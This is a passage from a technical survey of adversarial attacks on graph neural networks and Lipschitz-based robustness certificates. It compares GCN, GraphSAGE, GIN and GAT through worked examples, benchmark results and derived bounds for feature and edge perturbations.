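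This case is extreme, since Cora's features are zeros and ones and no paper has a value of −1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a trained two-layer GCN. For every paper in Cora and Citeseer, they tried every way of adding or removing one of its edges and checked whether any changed the prediction. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of the papers in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer. Removing one edge could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%, and adding an edge also worked for all of those papers. One paper's prediction changed even though the paper had 12 neighbours and every paper within two steps of it belonged to its own class.

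These rates are far above the roughly 30% that Ngo and colleagues measured for Nettack and similar attacks limited to one change. The difference comes largely from the test conditions. Chen and colleagues tried every edge on the real model, whereas a grey-box attacker uses a surrogate to choose one edge. Ngo and colleagues also chose a fifth of their targets for high degree and another fifth for high margin.

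### A worked example

A single layer with one feature shows how few edges an attacker may need. Suppose that a positive output means topic 1 and a negative output means topic 2. The target has feature +1 and two neighbours with feature +1, each of which has degree 10 counting the self-edge. The attacker links the target to isolated nodes whose feature is −1. Leaving out the learned weights and the ReLU, the GCN's output for the target after zero, one and two links is

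1/3 + 2/√(3·10) = 0.698

1/4 + 2/√(4·10) − 1/√(4·2) = 0.213

1/5 + 2/√(5·10) − 2/√(5·2) = −0.150

The first value is below 1 because a GCN's weights need not sum to 1. Adding two links flips the prediction, even though the target then has as many true neighbours as false ones and its own feature is still +1.

The cause is the GCN's degree weighting. An isolated node linked to the target has degree 2, counting its self-edge, so its weight is 1/√10, or 0.316, once the target has a second false link. Each true neighbour has a weight of 1/√50, or 0.141. The weighting gives the most influence to nodes with few edges, and the attacker can choose those nodes. If the false neighbours also had degree 10 after the attack, the attacker would need four of them.

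A plain mean over the target and its neighbours equals (3 − k)/(3 + k) after k added links. This is zero at three links and negative at four, so flipping it also takes four links. The table compares these models with two versions of GraphSAGE, in which the neighbours' average has weight 1 and the node's own feature has weight 1 or 0.5.

| Links added | GCN | Plain mean including the node | GraphSAGE, node weight 1 | GraphSAGE, node weight 0.5 |
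|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.500 | 1.333 | 0.833 |
| 2 | −0.150 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 4 | −0.687 | −0.143 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 7 | −1.265 | −0.400 | 0.444 | −0.056 |

Removing edges does not help the attacker here. Removing one true neighbour raises the GCN's output to 0.724, and removing both raises it to 1, because the target's own feature then makes up the whole average. Unlike an added edge, a removal can only take away support for the right class and cannot bring in evidence for a wrong one.

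Actual attacks also tend to use nodes with few edges. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) ran Nettack with a budget of one edge per target. On two graphs with little homophily, almost all the successful attacks connected the target to a node with one or two edges, and none used a node with more than five. Across five graphs, at least 99% of the successful attacks added an edge.

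### GraphSAGE's separate weight for the node itself

In the example, GraphSAGE's output after k links is

w + (2 − k)/(2 + k)

where w is the weight of the node's own feature. The neighbours' average approaches −1 as the attacker adds links but never reaches it. With w = 1 the output therefore stays positive, however many links the attacker adds. With w = 0.5, six links bring it to zero and the seventh flips it. The false neighbours' degrees make no difference, since a plain average gives every neighbour the same weight.

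Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified two-layer model without a ReLU. They compare a layer that averages over the node and its neighbours together with one that computes

((1 − α)D⁻¹A + αI) X W

Here α is the node's own share of the total weight. Suppose the graph is more homophilous than chance and an attacker makes one harmful change involving the target and a node of degree dₐ. If α is greater than 1/(1 + dₐ), the second layer limits the damage more than the first. This condition is hardest to meet when dₐ is low, and attackers prefer low-degree nodes. With dₐ = 1, α must exceed 1/2, so a GraphSAGE layer with equal weights does not meet the condition.

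The separate weight protects less in a deeper model, because the node's own vector in the second layer already contains its neighbours' features. Take two GraphSAGE layers with equal weights and no ReLU, and let the true neighbours' other neighbours all have feature +1. This time the attacker links the target to nodes with feature −1 that each have nine neighbours like themselves. After k links the output is

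(8 − 1.8k)/(2 + k)

and the fifth link turns it negative. A two-layer GCN flips after three links of this kind, if all the nodes around the true and false neighbours have degree 10 counting the self-edge. The gap between the two models is then much smaller than in a single layer.

Training also determines how much weight GraphSAGE gives a node's own features. If the neighbours predict the class better than those features do, GraphSAGE can learn to rely mostly on the neighbours, and the separate weight for the node's own features then offers little protection.

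In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GraphSAGE was more robust than the GCN. They chose 60 random targets in each of three rounds, let Nettack change as many edges as the target had, and trained the models on the altered graph. On Cora, accuracy on the targets fell from 82.8% to 18.3% for the GCN and from 82.2% to 36.7% for GraphSAGE. On Citeseer, the GCN ended at 20.6% and GraphSAGE at 31.7%. GraphSAGE has a separate path for the node's own features, but this does not guarantee greater robustness. GPR-GNN also has one, and its accuracy fell to 21.7% on Cora. On Citeseer, every GNN did worse than a network that ignored the edges.

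### The models under equal conditions

The largest comparison of undefended models is the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which took 453,461 training runs, about 354,500 of them for tuning. For each of five random splits of the smaller datasets, they tried up to 2,187 configurations per undefended model and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on clean data. They then trained it three times and attacked 50 correctly classified nodes each time: the ten with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest degrees, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest margins, and ten chosen at random. Each attack could change one to five edges.

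Ngo and colleagues conclude that GraphSAGE is more resilient than GCN, GIN and PNA, a model that combines several kinds of aggregation. Averaged over Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and all five budgets, Nettack's misclassification rate in evasion was 44.8% for GraphSAGE, 48.5% for GIN and about 51% for GCN. In poisoning, it was 47.97% for GraphSAGE and between 53.4% and 57.4% for the other three models.

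The overall average hides a large difference between datasets. The table gives Nettack's misclassification rates in poisoning, in percent.

| Dataset | GCN, 1 edge | GraphSAGE, 1 edge | GCN, 5 edges | GraphSAGE, 5 edges | GCN, mean of 5 budgets | GraphSAGE, mean of 5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5 | 27.1 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Citeseer | 36.4 | 24.9 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
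| PubMed | 34.1 | 23.7 | 58.4 | 42.3 | 52.6 | 36.1 |

GraphSAGE was harder to flip with a single edge than the GCN on all three datasets, but when all budgets are counted, its advantage comes almost entirely from PubMed. The separate weight may explain this. Kipf and Welling's words-only baseline came much closer to the GCN on PubMed than on the other two datasets, so a model can rely more on a paper's own words there, which makes false neighbours matter less.

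Two features of the benchmark make that explanation uncertain. Ngo and colleagues tuned each model's aggregation, with sum, mean and maximum as options, so the GraphSAGE they attacked did not always use the mean. Nettack also selected its changes using a GCN surrogate, which favours attacks on the GCN. PR-BCD, which used a GCN surrogate too, flipped 54.4% of the GCN's predictions but only 28.4% of GraphSAGE's with five poisoned edges on PubMed. A mismatched surrogate cannot fully explain GraphSAGE's advantage, however, because GIN and PNA also differed from Nettack's surrogate and did no better than the GCN under poisoning.

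On ogbn-arxiv, which model was more vulnerable depended on the attack. Ngo and colleagues report only three attacks, on two models and a single split, because most attacks were too slow or needed too much memory for this graph. The most damaging was SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target and uses a GCN without ReLUs as its surrogate. With five edges in evasion, it flipped 71.33% of GraphSAGE's predictions and 58.67% of the GCN's. PR-BCD flipped more of the GCN's predictions (39.3%) than GraphSAGE's (28.0%). The reason for the reversal under SGA is unclear. A mismatched surrogate would have made GraphSAGE look more robust, and with 150 attacks on each model, the gap amounts to 19 targets. Still, the results show that GraphSAGE can have a low flip rate under one attack and a high one under another.

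### Why high-degree nodes are harder to flip

Each neighbour's share of an average shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. If the target in the worked example had ten true neighbours instead of two, the attacker would need five links to isolated nodes to flip the GCN's prediction, up from two. With a plain mean, the attacker would need 12, up from four. Because the GCN weights neighbours by degree, an attacker can outweigh a large neighbourhood with fewer false neighbours than true ones, but the number needed still rises with the target's degree.

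Ngo and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind. They averaged the misclassification rates of three leading attacks in evasion over the four undefended models:

| Degree of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is somewhat uneven. On Cora, the rate rises back to 47% at degree 12, though estimates for individual degrees above ten vary widely. Under poisoning, rates for the ten highest-degree targets ranged from 5% to 28%, depending on the attack.

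Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests on small, sparse graphs exaggerate how fragile GNNs are. That is probably true of the average node in a dense network, but such networks also contain nodes with few edges, and an attacker may care about only one of them. Even on ogbn-arxiv, which is much denser than Cora, SGA flipped 36.7% of the GCN's predictions with one edge.

### Graphs with little homophily

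Zhu and colleagues prove for their simplified GCN that, on a homophilous graph, changing a single edge can hurt a target node only if it adds a link to a node in another class or removes a link to one in its own class. All of Nettack's successful one-edge attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed fitted this pattern.

Under heterophily, the theory also allows the opposite attack. If a class usually links to other classes, a new neighbour from the same class can mislead the model, provided that both nodes have enough edges. In practice, Nettack chose partners with few edges, and every successful attack still joined nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes. More generally, according to work surveyed in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), attackers on both homophilic and heterophilic graphs tend to connect nodes whose neighbours have dissimilar features.

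Ngo and colleagues found the GCN's predictions especially easy to change on their two heterophilic graphs. With one edge, the fast gradient attack changed 62.4% of them on both Squirrel and Chameleon, against 30.8% and 28.9% for GraphSAGE. Nodes in these graphs have many edges on average, which should protect them, but the contributions of neighbours from different classes probably largely cancel out, so even a small change can alter a prediction. Nettack changed only 1.9% and 3.1% of the GCN's predictions, so a test with Nettack alone would have made the GCN look almost immune.

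### How feature changes spread

Averaging also exposes a node to changes in other nodes' features. In the worked example, changing both neighbours' features from +1 to −1 lowers the GCN's output from 0.698 to 1/3 − 2/√30 ≈ −0.032. Changing only the target's own feature lowers it to 0.032, which is still positive. GraphSAGE with equal weights falls from 2 to 0 in either case. With a larger node weight, the target's own feature would determine the output's sign, so the separate weight that protects a node against false edges also makes it more sensitive to changes in its own features.

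In a GCN with L layers and no ReLU, such as Nettack's two-layer surrogate, the effect of node u's features on node v is the entry of Âᴸ for that pair. This entry is a sum over all walks of L steps from u to v, where a self-edge counts as a step, and each walk contributes the product of the weights along it. Suppose the two neighbours in the example have eight other neighbours each, all different and all of degree 10 counting the self-edge. In a two-layer GCN, raising the target's own feature by 1 then raises its output by 0.178. The same change adds 0.079 if made to a direct neighbour and 0.018 if made to a node two steps away. Changing all 16 nodes two steps away adds 0.292, out of a total of 0.628 for changing every node. An attacker who controls many nodes two steps away can therefore do more damage than one who controls only the target.

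Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derive an upper bound on the effect of feature attacks, and this bound grows with such sums over walks. They infer that these attacks can do more damage in dense graphs, where a change can travel along more walks. However, density alone does not increase the sums. The paper uses the propagation matrix D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2), without self-edges. If every node has d edges, each step has weight 1/d and the weights of the walks from any node sum to 1, whatever d is. The sums grow when degrees are uneven. For example, if a node is joined to 25 others that have no further edges, the weights of its one-step walks sum to 25/√25, or 5.

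A target node with more neighbours is usually better protected, because each neighbour's features count for less. In the feature attacks of Ngo and colleagues, the average misclassification rate was 11.92% for high-degree nodes and 94.85% for low-degree ones. Nettack was again the strongest attack overall. Its misclassification rates in evasion on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed average about 51% for the GCN, 46% for GraphSAGE and 45% for GIN.

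For the GCN and GraphSAGE, these averages are within about one percentage point of those for edge attacks, and many individual results match almost as closely. This is surprising, since *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* cites strong evidence that changing edges is more effective than changing features. On Cora, one feature change inserts or deletes a single word, whereas a new edge brings in all of another paper's words. The results may be so close because some of the feature variants also changed edges, as the original Nettack can. Until other researchers repeat the experiment, its results are weak evidence that a changed word does as much harm as a false edge.

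## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees when features change

When its weights and graph are fixed, a GNN is a function of the feature matrix X, and the weights limit how far a change of a given size in X can move the logits. This limit does not cover edge changes or poisoning, because both change the function itself.

### The GCN

Write ΔX for the attacker's change and ‖ΔX‖ for its Euclidean length over all entries. Multiplying by a matrix, from the left or the right, stretches this length by at most that matrix's spectral norm, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If the input of a GCN layer changes by ΔH, its output therefore changes by at most

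‖Â ΔH W‖ ≤ ‖Â‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ · ‖ΔH‖

The first layer's output is the second layer's input, so the factors multiply. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list this as the composition rule for Lipschitz constants. With L for the resulting Lipschitz bound, a two-layer GCN has

L = ‖Â‖₂² · ‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂

The bound then does not depend on the graph, because ‖Â‖₂ = 1. Since Â is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Suppose Âv = λv, and let u be the vector with entries vᵢ/√d̂ᵢ. Averaging u over each node and its neighbours gives λu. An average cannot be larger in absolute value than every number in it, so |λ| is at most 1. The eigenvalue 1 occurs when all entries of u are equal. In the three-paper graph this is v = (√3, √2, √2), which Â leaves unchanged.

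The Lipschitz constant of a GCN is at most the product of its weights' spectral norms, for any graph. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) gives a more general result for graph filters, which multiply each eigenvector of the propagation matrix by some function of its eigenvalue. The filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of that function over those eigenvalues. For a GCN, the function is the eigenvalue λ itself, and its largest absolute value is 1.

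The choice of norm greatly affects the size of the bound. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) derives a similar inequality for one layer but uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) for the propagation matrix and the weights. In a graph of 2,708 nodes with four neighbours each, the Frobenius norm of the propagation matrix Â is √(2,708/5), or about 23. Over two layers, that alone would make the bound more than 500 times larger.

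### GraphSAGE and GIN

A GraphSAGE layer, σ(H W₁ + D⁻¹A H W₂), adds two terms. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the bound for one layer is

‖W₁‖₂ + ‖D⁻¹A‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂

and the bound for the network is the product over its layers. Unlike Â, the matrix D⁻¹A is not symmetric, and its spectral norm can exceed 1 even though it only takes averages.

In a star graph, for example, one central node has nine neighbours, the leaves, which have no other edges. Raising only the centre's feature by 1 is a change of length 1. Each leaf's only neighbour is the centre, so each leaf's average rises by 1 and the output moves by √9 = 3. Changing only the leaves moves only the centre's average, by at most a third of the change's length. These two effects involve separate inputs and separate outputs, so the spectral norm is the larger of the two factors, 3. For a star with k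 leaves, it is √k.

In a GCN, each leaf would receive the centre's change with weight 1/√(10·2), or 0.22, and the whole output would move by 0.68. The degree weighting that lets attackers flip a GCN's predictions through nodes with few edges therefore also limits the effect of changing nodes with many edges.

The GraphSAGE bound applies only to implementations that leave out the original algorithm's step of rescaling vectors to length 1, as many do. Near the zero vector, a tiny change can reverse the rescaled vector, so no Lipschitz constant covers that step for all inputs.

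Because GIN sums instead of averaging, its propagation matrix is (1 + ε)I + A, and if 1 + ε is not negative, the bound for one layer is

Lip(MLP) · (1 + ε + ‖A‖₂)

where Lip(MLP) is at most the product of the spectral norms inside the small network. ‖A‖₂ lies between the square root of the highest degree and the highest degree. A single node with 100 neighbours therefore makes the graph's factor at least 11 per layer when ε is 0, and at least 121 over two layers. A GIN needs much smaller weights than a GCN to reach the same bound on the same graph.

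Abbahaddou and colleagues derived a different bound for GIN, which limits the probability that an attack moves the output by more than a chosen threshold. It assumes features of limited size and uses the attacker's budget plus a term that depends on that size, the number of layers and the highest node degree. This term keeps the bound positive even when the budget is zero and the output cannot change, so the bound is of little use against small attacks.

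| Model | Bound for one layer | Star with nine leaves, weight norms of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | ‖W‖₂ | 1 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | ‖W₁‖₂ + ‖D⁻¹A‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ | 4 |
| GIN, ε = 0 | Lip(MLP) · (1 + ‖A‖₂) | 4 |
| GAT | none for unrestricted inputs | none |

### Why attention needs an extra condition

In a GAT the propagation weights depend on the features, so a feature change can also shift a node's attention from one neighbour to another. The resulting change in the output depends on how different the two neighbours are.

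The effect is easiest to see in the dot-product attention of transformers, where the score between two nodes is the product of their vectors. Suppose a node with a single feature x attends to two neighbours with features r and −r, and leave out the learned weights. The output is

r · (e^(xr) − e^(−xr)) / (e^(xr) + e^(−xr)) = r · tanh(xr)

The slope of this function at x = 0 is r², so a tiny change in x moves the output 100 times as far when r is 10 and 10,000 times as far when r is 100. No single Lipschitz constant works for every r. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz under any of the usual norms. A GAT computes its scores from a sum instead of a product, so the slope grows in proportion to r, which is slower but still without limit.

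One remedy is to restrict the inputs. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), self-attention is Lipschitz if all input vectors lie within a ball of fixed radius, and this restriction matters little in practice because real inputs are bounded anyway. Word counts, for example, are bounded, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the radius, and the inputs to hidden layers need their own bound.

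The other remedy is to normalise the scores. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, divide each score by the size of the score function's weights and by the length of the longest vector in the neighbourhood. When one node attends to n vectors, their bound for its output is

e/√n + √8

or about 4.2 for four vectors, before multiplying by the norm of the layer's weight matrix. A bound for the whole graph would be larger, since one node can belong to many neighbourhoods. Dasoulas and colleagues wanted to train deep networks, and their experiments do not involve attacks. On Cora, the normalisation raised the accuracy of a 30-layer GAT from 29.5% to 69.3%.

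### The certified radius

A certificate also needs the margin m, here measured on the logits. The cheapest way to reduce it is to lower the correct class's logit and raise its nearest rival's by the same amount t. The logits then move a distance of √2·t and the margin shrinks by 2t, so the margin can shrink by at most √2 times the distance that the logits move. After any feature change it is still at least

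m − √2 · L · ‖ΔX‖

and the prediction cannot change while

‖ΔX‖ < m / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If a GCN's weight matrices have spectral norms of 2 and 1.5, L is 3, and a paper with a margin of 1.2 has a radius of 1.2/(√2·3), or about 0.283.

Whether 0.283 is large depends on the features. If they are raw zeros and ones, flipping one changes the feature vector by a distance of 1, so the certificate does not cover the insertion of a single word. To cover one, the same network would need a margin above 4.24, which corresponds to softmax odds of about 70 to 1 for the correct class over the next most likely class.

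Many implementations, however, divide each row of X by its sum. A paper with 20 words then has 20 entries of 1/20. Adding a word creates an entry of 1/21 and lowers the other 20 entries from 1/20 to 1/21, so the change has length

√((1/21)² + 20·(1/20 − 1/21)²) = 1/√420 ≈ 0.049

Adding one word to each of k different papers gives a change of length √(k/420), which stays below 0.283 for k up to 33. So the certificate covers up to 33 added words, each on a different paper, even if the attacker knows the model completely.

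Adding words to the same paper moves its row even less. The distance for k added words is √(k/(20(20 + k))), which stays below 0.224 for every k, so the certificate covers any number of added words on one paper. It even covers replacing 15 of the 20 words. A paper changed that much may well be about a different topic, and if its own words are the main evidence of its topic, the guarantee describes over-robustness.

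For continuous features, the radius has to be compared with the norm that limits the attacker. Each paper in ogbn-arxiv has 128 features. If an attacker can shift every feature of one paper by up to ε, the largest change has Euclidean length ε√128, so a radius of 0.283 covers ε up to 0.025. If the attacker can do this to all 169,343 papers, the same radius covers ε only up to about 0.00006, so a Euclidean certificate is a poor match for attacks that make small changes everywhere.

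If the margin is measured on probabilities, the certificate also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the softmax function. Older papers often used 1 for this constant, but Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is 1/2. The certified radius is therefore √2·p/L, where p is the probability margin. This radius is never larger than the one computed from the logits, because p is at most half the logit margin m, so there is no reason to prefer it.

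### Why a small constant proves nothing by itself

If the GCN above has no bias terms (constants added in each layer), halving every entry of both weight matrices divides every logit of every node by four, because halving the input of a ReLU halves its output. The bound falls from 3 to 0.75 and the paper's margin from 1.2 to 0.3, so the radius is 0.3/(√2·0.75), still 0.283. Each node's highest logit remains its highest, so the new network makes the same predictions as before on every input. Exactly the same attacks succeed against it, so the smaller Lipschitz bound has not made it more robust.

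Bias terms do not prevent this. Halving the first layer's biases and dividing the second layer's by four gives the same result.

Models should be compared by the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. A smaller constant, or smaller weights, does not by itself show that a model is more robust. Controlling the constant can still help, because the usual training loss is sensitive to scale. A margin of 1.2 gives the correct class odds of 3.3 to 1 against its nearest rival, while a margin of 0.3 gives only 1.35 to 1, so halving the weights increases the loss. If the weights must stay small, training can lower the loss only by producing larger margins at the same weight norms. Whether it does so has to be tested experimentally.

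Rescaling the features raises the same issue. Dividing each row by its sum makes the attacker's changes about 20 times shorter in the example, but it shrinks the model's input just as much. A row with 20 entries of 1/20 has length 0.224. If the propagation weights reaching the target sum to about 1, as they do in a regular graph, a network with L = 3 and no biases can produce logits of length at most 0.67, and therefore a margin of at most 0.95. A margin of 1.2 requires bias terms. Without them, the radius could not exceed 0.224 whatever the weights, which is enough for 20 added words on different papers but not for 33.

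### Why product bounds are loose

The product of the layers' norms is easy to compute but can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the true constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the product was too large by factors from about a hundred to more than 10²⁰. A bound that is too large is still valid, but it shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

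Part of the excess arises because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose that one layer multiplies a vector's first entry by 2 and its second by 0.1, and that the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, yet together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length. ReLU adds to the problem. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

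where the product is a million. Since y is never negative, z is always zero and the true constant is 0.

Biases also affect the true Lipschitz constant, although they do not appear in the product bound. In the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b), both layers have weight norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1 when b is nonzero and 0 when b is 0. The gap can widen with more neurons. Kuang and colleagues prove that for some two-layer networks with d hidden neurons, the product grows in proportion to d, while the biases alone determine whether the true constant also grows.

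The product can even differ between two networks that compute the same function. Dividing all the weights leading into one hidden neuron by 1,000 and multiplying the weights leading out of it by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but can make the product up to 1,000 times larger. A large product may therefore reflect only how the weights are distributed between layers.

In a GNN there is a further source of looseness, which comes from the graph. The bound limits the combined movement of all nodes' logits, whereas a certificate concerns one target v. In a two-layer GCN, the target's own logits move by at most

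‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · Σᵤ [Â²]ᵥᵤ · ‖ΔXᵤ‖

where ΔXᵤ is the change in node u's features. This holds because the entries of Â are never negative, so one can bound the change along each walk separately and add up the results. Abbahaddou and colleagues use similar sums over walks in their GCN bound, though they take the largest sum in the graph, or the total, where this formula uses the target's.

In the two-layer example from the previous section, the entries of Â² are 0.178 for the target itself, 0.079 for each of its two neighbours and 0.018 for each of the 16 nodes two steps away. With L = 3, a raw flip in the target's own features lowers its margin by at most √2·3·0.178, or 0.75. A flip in a neighbour's features lowers it by at most 0.34, and a flip in those of a node two steps away by at most 0.08. With a margin of 1.2, the prediction is therefore safe against any single flip, whereas the certificate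 for the whole graph covered none. The radius for arbitrary changes rises from 0.283 to 1.27.

The same reasoning removes most of what the star adds to GraphSAGE's bound. Each row of D⁻¹A sums to 1, so the bound for a single target can use 1 in place of ‖D⁻¹A‖₂. With weight norms of 1, the two-layer bound on the star drops from 16 to 4. The earlier factor of 3 was correct, but it measured the combined change in all nine leaves. GIN's two-layer bound for the star's centre drops only from 16 to 11.7, because GIN does not divide its sums by the number of neighbours.

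*Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint* (Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues, 2024) also tightens the bound on the weights, using graph spectral theory to derive a tight constant for a wide range of GNNs when only the features change. A direct calculation would treat a layer as one matrix acting on all features of all nodes, whereas this method uses matrices smaller by a factor of n², where n is the number of nodes. The reduction is easiest to understand in a linear layer H W₁ + S H W₂ with a symmetric propagation matrix S. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies by W₁ + λW₂, so its exact constant is the largest value of ‖W₁ + λW₂‖₂ over the eigenvalues. That constant can be well below the sum of the separate norms if the two matrices stretch different directions.

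Jia and Zhang avoid the product in another way. For each node, they compute the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its own features, combine them into one number, and then take the largest number across all nodes. This takes little enough computation to use during training, but it is not a certificate, because the derivatives give the network's slope only at the current features and the slope may be steeper elsewhere. These derivatives also leave out the effect of a node's features on its neighbours' outputs, which an influencer attack exploits.

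### Training a network so that its product bound is tight

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product is a poor bound for an arbitrary network and propose to train networks for which it is a good one. They add the product itself to the training loss:

training loss + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on each matrix's largest stretch. Training can therefore strengthen the weaker directions at no cost until the matrix stretches all of them about equally, and then it no longer matters much which direction the next layer favours. For a deep linear network that has to reproduce its input, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product is smallest exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally, and that it then equals the true constant. For nonlinear networks they rely on experiments.

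Since the true constant is impractical to compute, they compared the product with a lower bound on the constant, which they found by searching for two inputs with the steepest slope between them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the results with and without the penalty were as follows.

| | No penalty | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 187.3 | 5.69 |
| Lower bound found by search | 59.0 | 5.18 |
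| Ratio | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| Test error | 1.70% | 1.41% |
| Error under attack, ε = 0.5 | 13.04% | 4.90% |

With the penalty, the product was at most 10% above the true constant. The true constant also fell by a factor of at least ten, because the penalised network's upper bound is less than a tenth of the other network's lower bound. That drop alone would not show that the penalised network is more robust, by the rescaling argument. The error under attack is better evidence, since dividing all the logits by the same number would not have changed it. However, the attack was projected gradient descent with 40 steps, and a stronger attack might find more errors.

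The experiments covered only MNIST and Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and did not include graph networks. Kuang and colleagues also changed the architecture, replacing the usual activations with ones such as paired sines and cosines, which never go flat as ReLU does for negative inputs. In their comparison of activations, ReLU, the standard choice in a GCN, often had the loosest bounds and the worst fit. But most GNNs have only two or three layers, so the excess in the bound multiplies across few layers.

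Limiting the product may also make a network less flexible. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) points out that this restricts a network more than limiting the true constant would, which makes some functions harder to approximate. A network may compute a smooth function with weights whose product is large, and a limit on the product rules those weights out. The lower test error on MNIST suggests the restriction did no harm on an easy task.

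For a GCN, the penalty could tighten only the part of the bound that comes from the weights. The gap between the bound for the whole graph and the bound for a single target depends on the edges. In the example above, the two bounds differed by a factor of 4.5, and no choice of weights would close that gap.

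## What a Lipschitz bound says when edges change

An edge attack changes the propagation matrix Â, which is part of the network itself, while a feature attack changes only the input. Abbahaddou and colleagues point out that altering a graph also alters how a GNN processes it, whereas an ordinary neural network stays the same when its input changes. The bounds in the previous section hold only for a fixed Â. When only edges change, ΔX is zero, so L·‖ΔX‖ is zero even if the logits change a lot.

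Fixing the weights and features and treating Â as the input gives a separate bound. Like the feature bound, it covers only evasion attacks.

### Changing one layer at a time

Write Â′ for the propagation matrix after the attack and ΔÂ for Â′ − Â. A two-layer GCN without biases has the logits

Â H W₁, where H = ReLU(Â X W₀)

After the attack both layers use Â′, and H becomes H′ = ReLU(Â′ X W₀). The change in the logits splits into two parts:

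Â′H′W₁ − ÂHW₁ = ΔÂ H W₁ + Â′(H′ − H)W₁

The term ΔÂ H W₁ is the effect of switching to the new matrix only in the output layer. Since ‖Â‖₂ = 1 and ReLU never lengthens a vector, H has length at most ‖X‖·‖W₀‖₂, where ‖X‖ is the Euclidean length over all entries. The length of the term is therefore at most ‖ΔÂ‖₂·‖X‖·‖W₀‖₂·‖W₁‖₂.

The other term is the effect of switching the hidden layer. H′ and H differ by at most ‖ΔÂ‖₂·‖X‖·‖W₀‖₂, and Â′ does not stretch this difference, because the propagation matrix of the attacked graph also has spectral norm 1. Multiplying by W₁ gives the same limit as before, so the logits move by at most

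2 · ‖ΔÂ‖₂ · ‖X‖ · ‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂

With k layers, the 2 in the bound becomes k. Biases in the last layer cancel out. A bias vector b in the hidden layer can increase the norm of H by up to √n·‖b‖ on a graph of n nodes, which makes the bound larger.

The product of the weight norms is L, the GCN's bound for feature changes. The corresponding constant for edge changes is 2·L·‖X‖, so it depends on the features themselves and not only on how much they change. A node with margin m keeps its prediction if

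‖ΔÂ‖₂ < m / (2√2 · L · ‖X‖)

If all 2,708 papers in a graph of Cora's size have 20 words each and every row of X sums to 1, ‖X‖ is about 11.6. If the earlier network with L = 3 has biases only in its last layer, the certificate for a paper with a margin of 1.2 then covers changes to Â of up to 0.012.

### Two published versions

Abbahaddou and colleagues give an edge bound for a GCN with k layers. If the attack changes the propagation matrix by at most ε, the probability that the output moves by more than a threshold τ is at most

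L · ‖X‖ · ε · (1 + k·L) / τ

Even before the division by τ, this formula differs from the bound above. For two layers and L = 3, it gives 21·‖X‖·ε, whereas changing one layer at a time gives 6·‖X‖·ε. The first is larger because part of the proof counts the weight norms twice. The proof also assumes that every layer after the first has a weight norm of at least 1. Even under that assumption, the formula can be too small. With norms of 0.25 and 1, it gives 0.375·‖X‖·ε, but the two layers' contributions add up to 0.5·‖X‖·ε. The simpler bound is safer for networks with small weights, which Lipschitz control tends to produce.

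The division by τ comes from Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold, given its average. This step discards information. If no permitted attack can move the output by more than 0.5, a movement above 1 is impossible, but Markov's inequality only bounds its probability by 0.5.

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, derive exactly 2·L·‖X‖·ε for a two-layer GCN. Their final theorem looks different because their defence adds random noise inside the network, so each graph produces a distribution of outputs. They measure the distance between two such distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussian noise with variance β, this is the squared distance between the means divided by 2β, so their bound is

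(2 · L · ‖X‖ · ε)² / (2β)

More noise lowers the divergence without necessarily improving the predictions. Suppose an attack moves an average output from 0.698 to −0.150, where a positive output is correct. Raising β from 1 to 10 reduces the divergence from 0.36 to 0.036. But it also reduces how often the noisy output is correct before the attack, from 76% to 59%.

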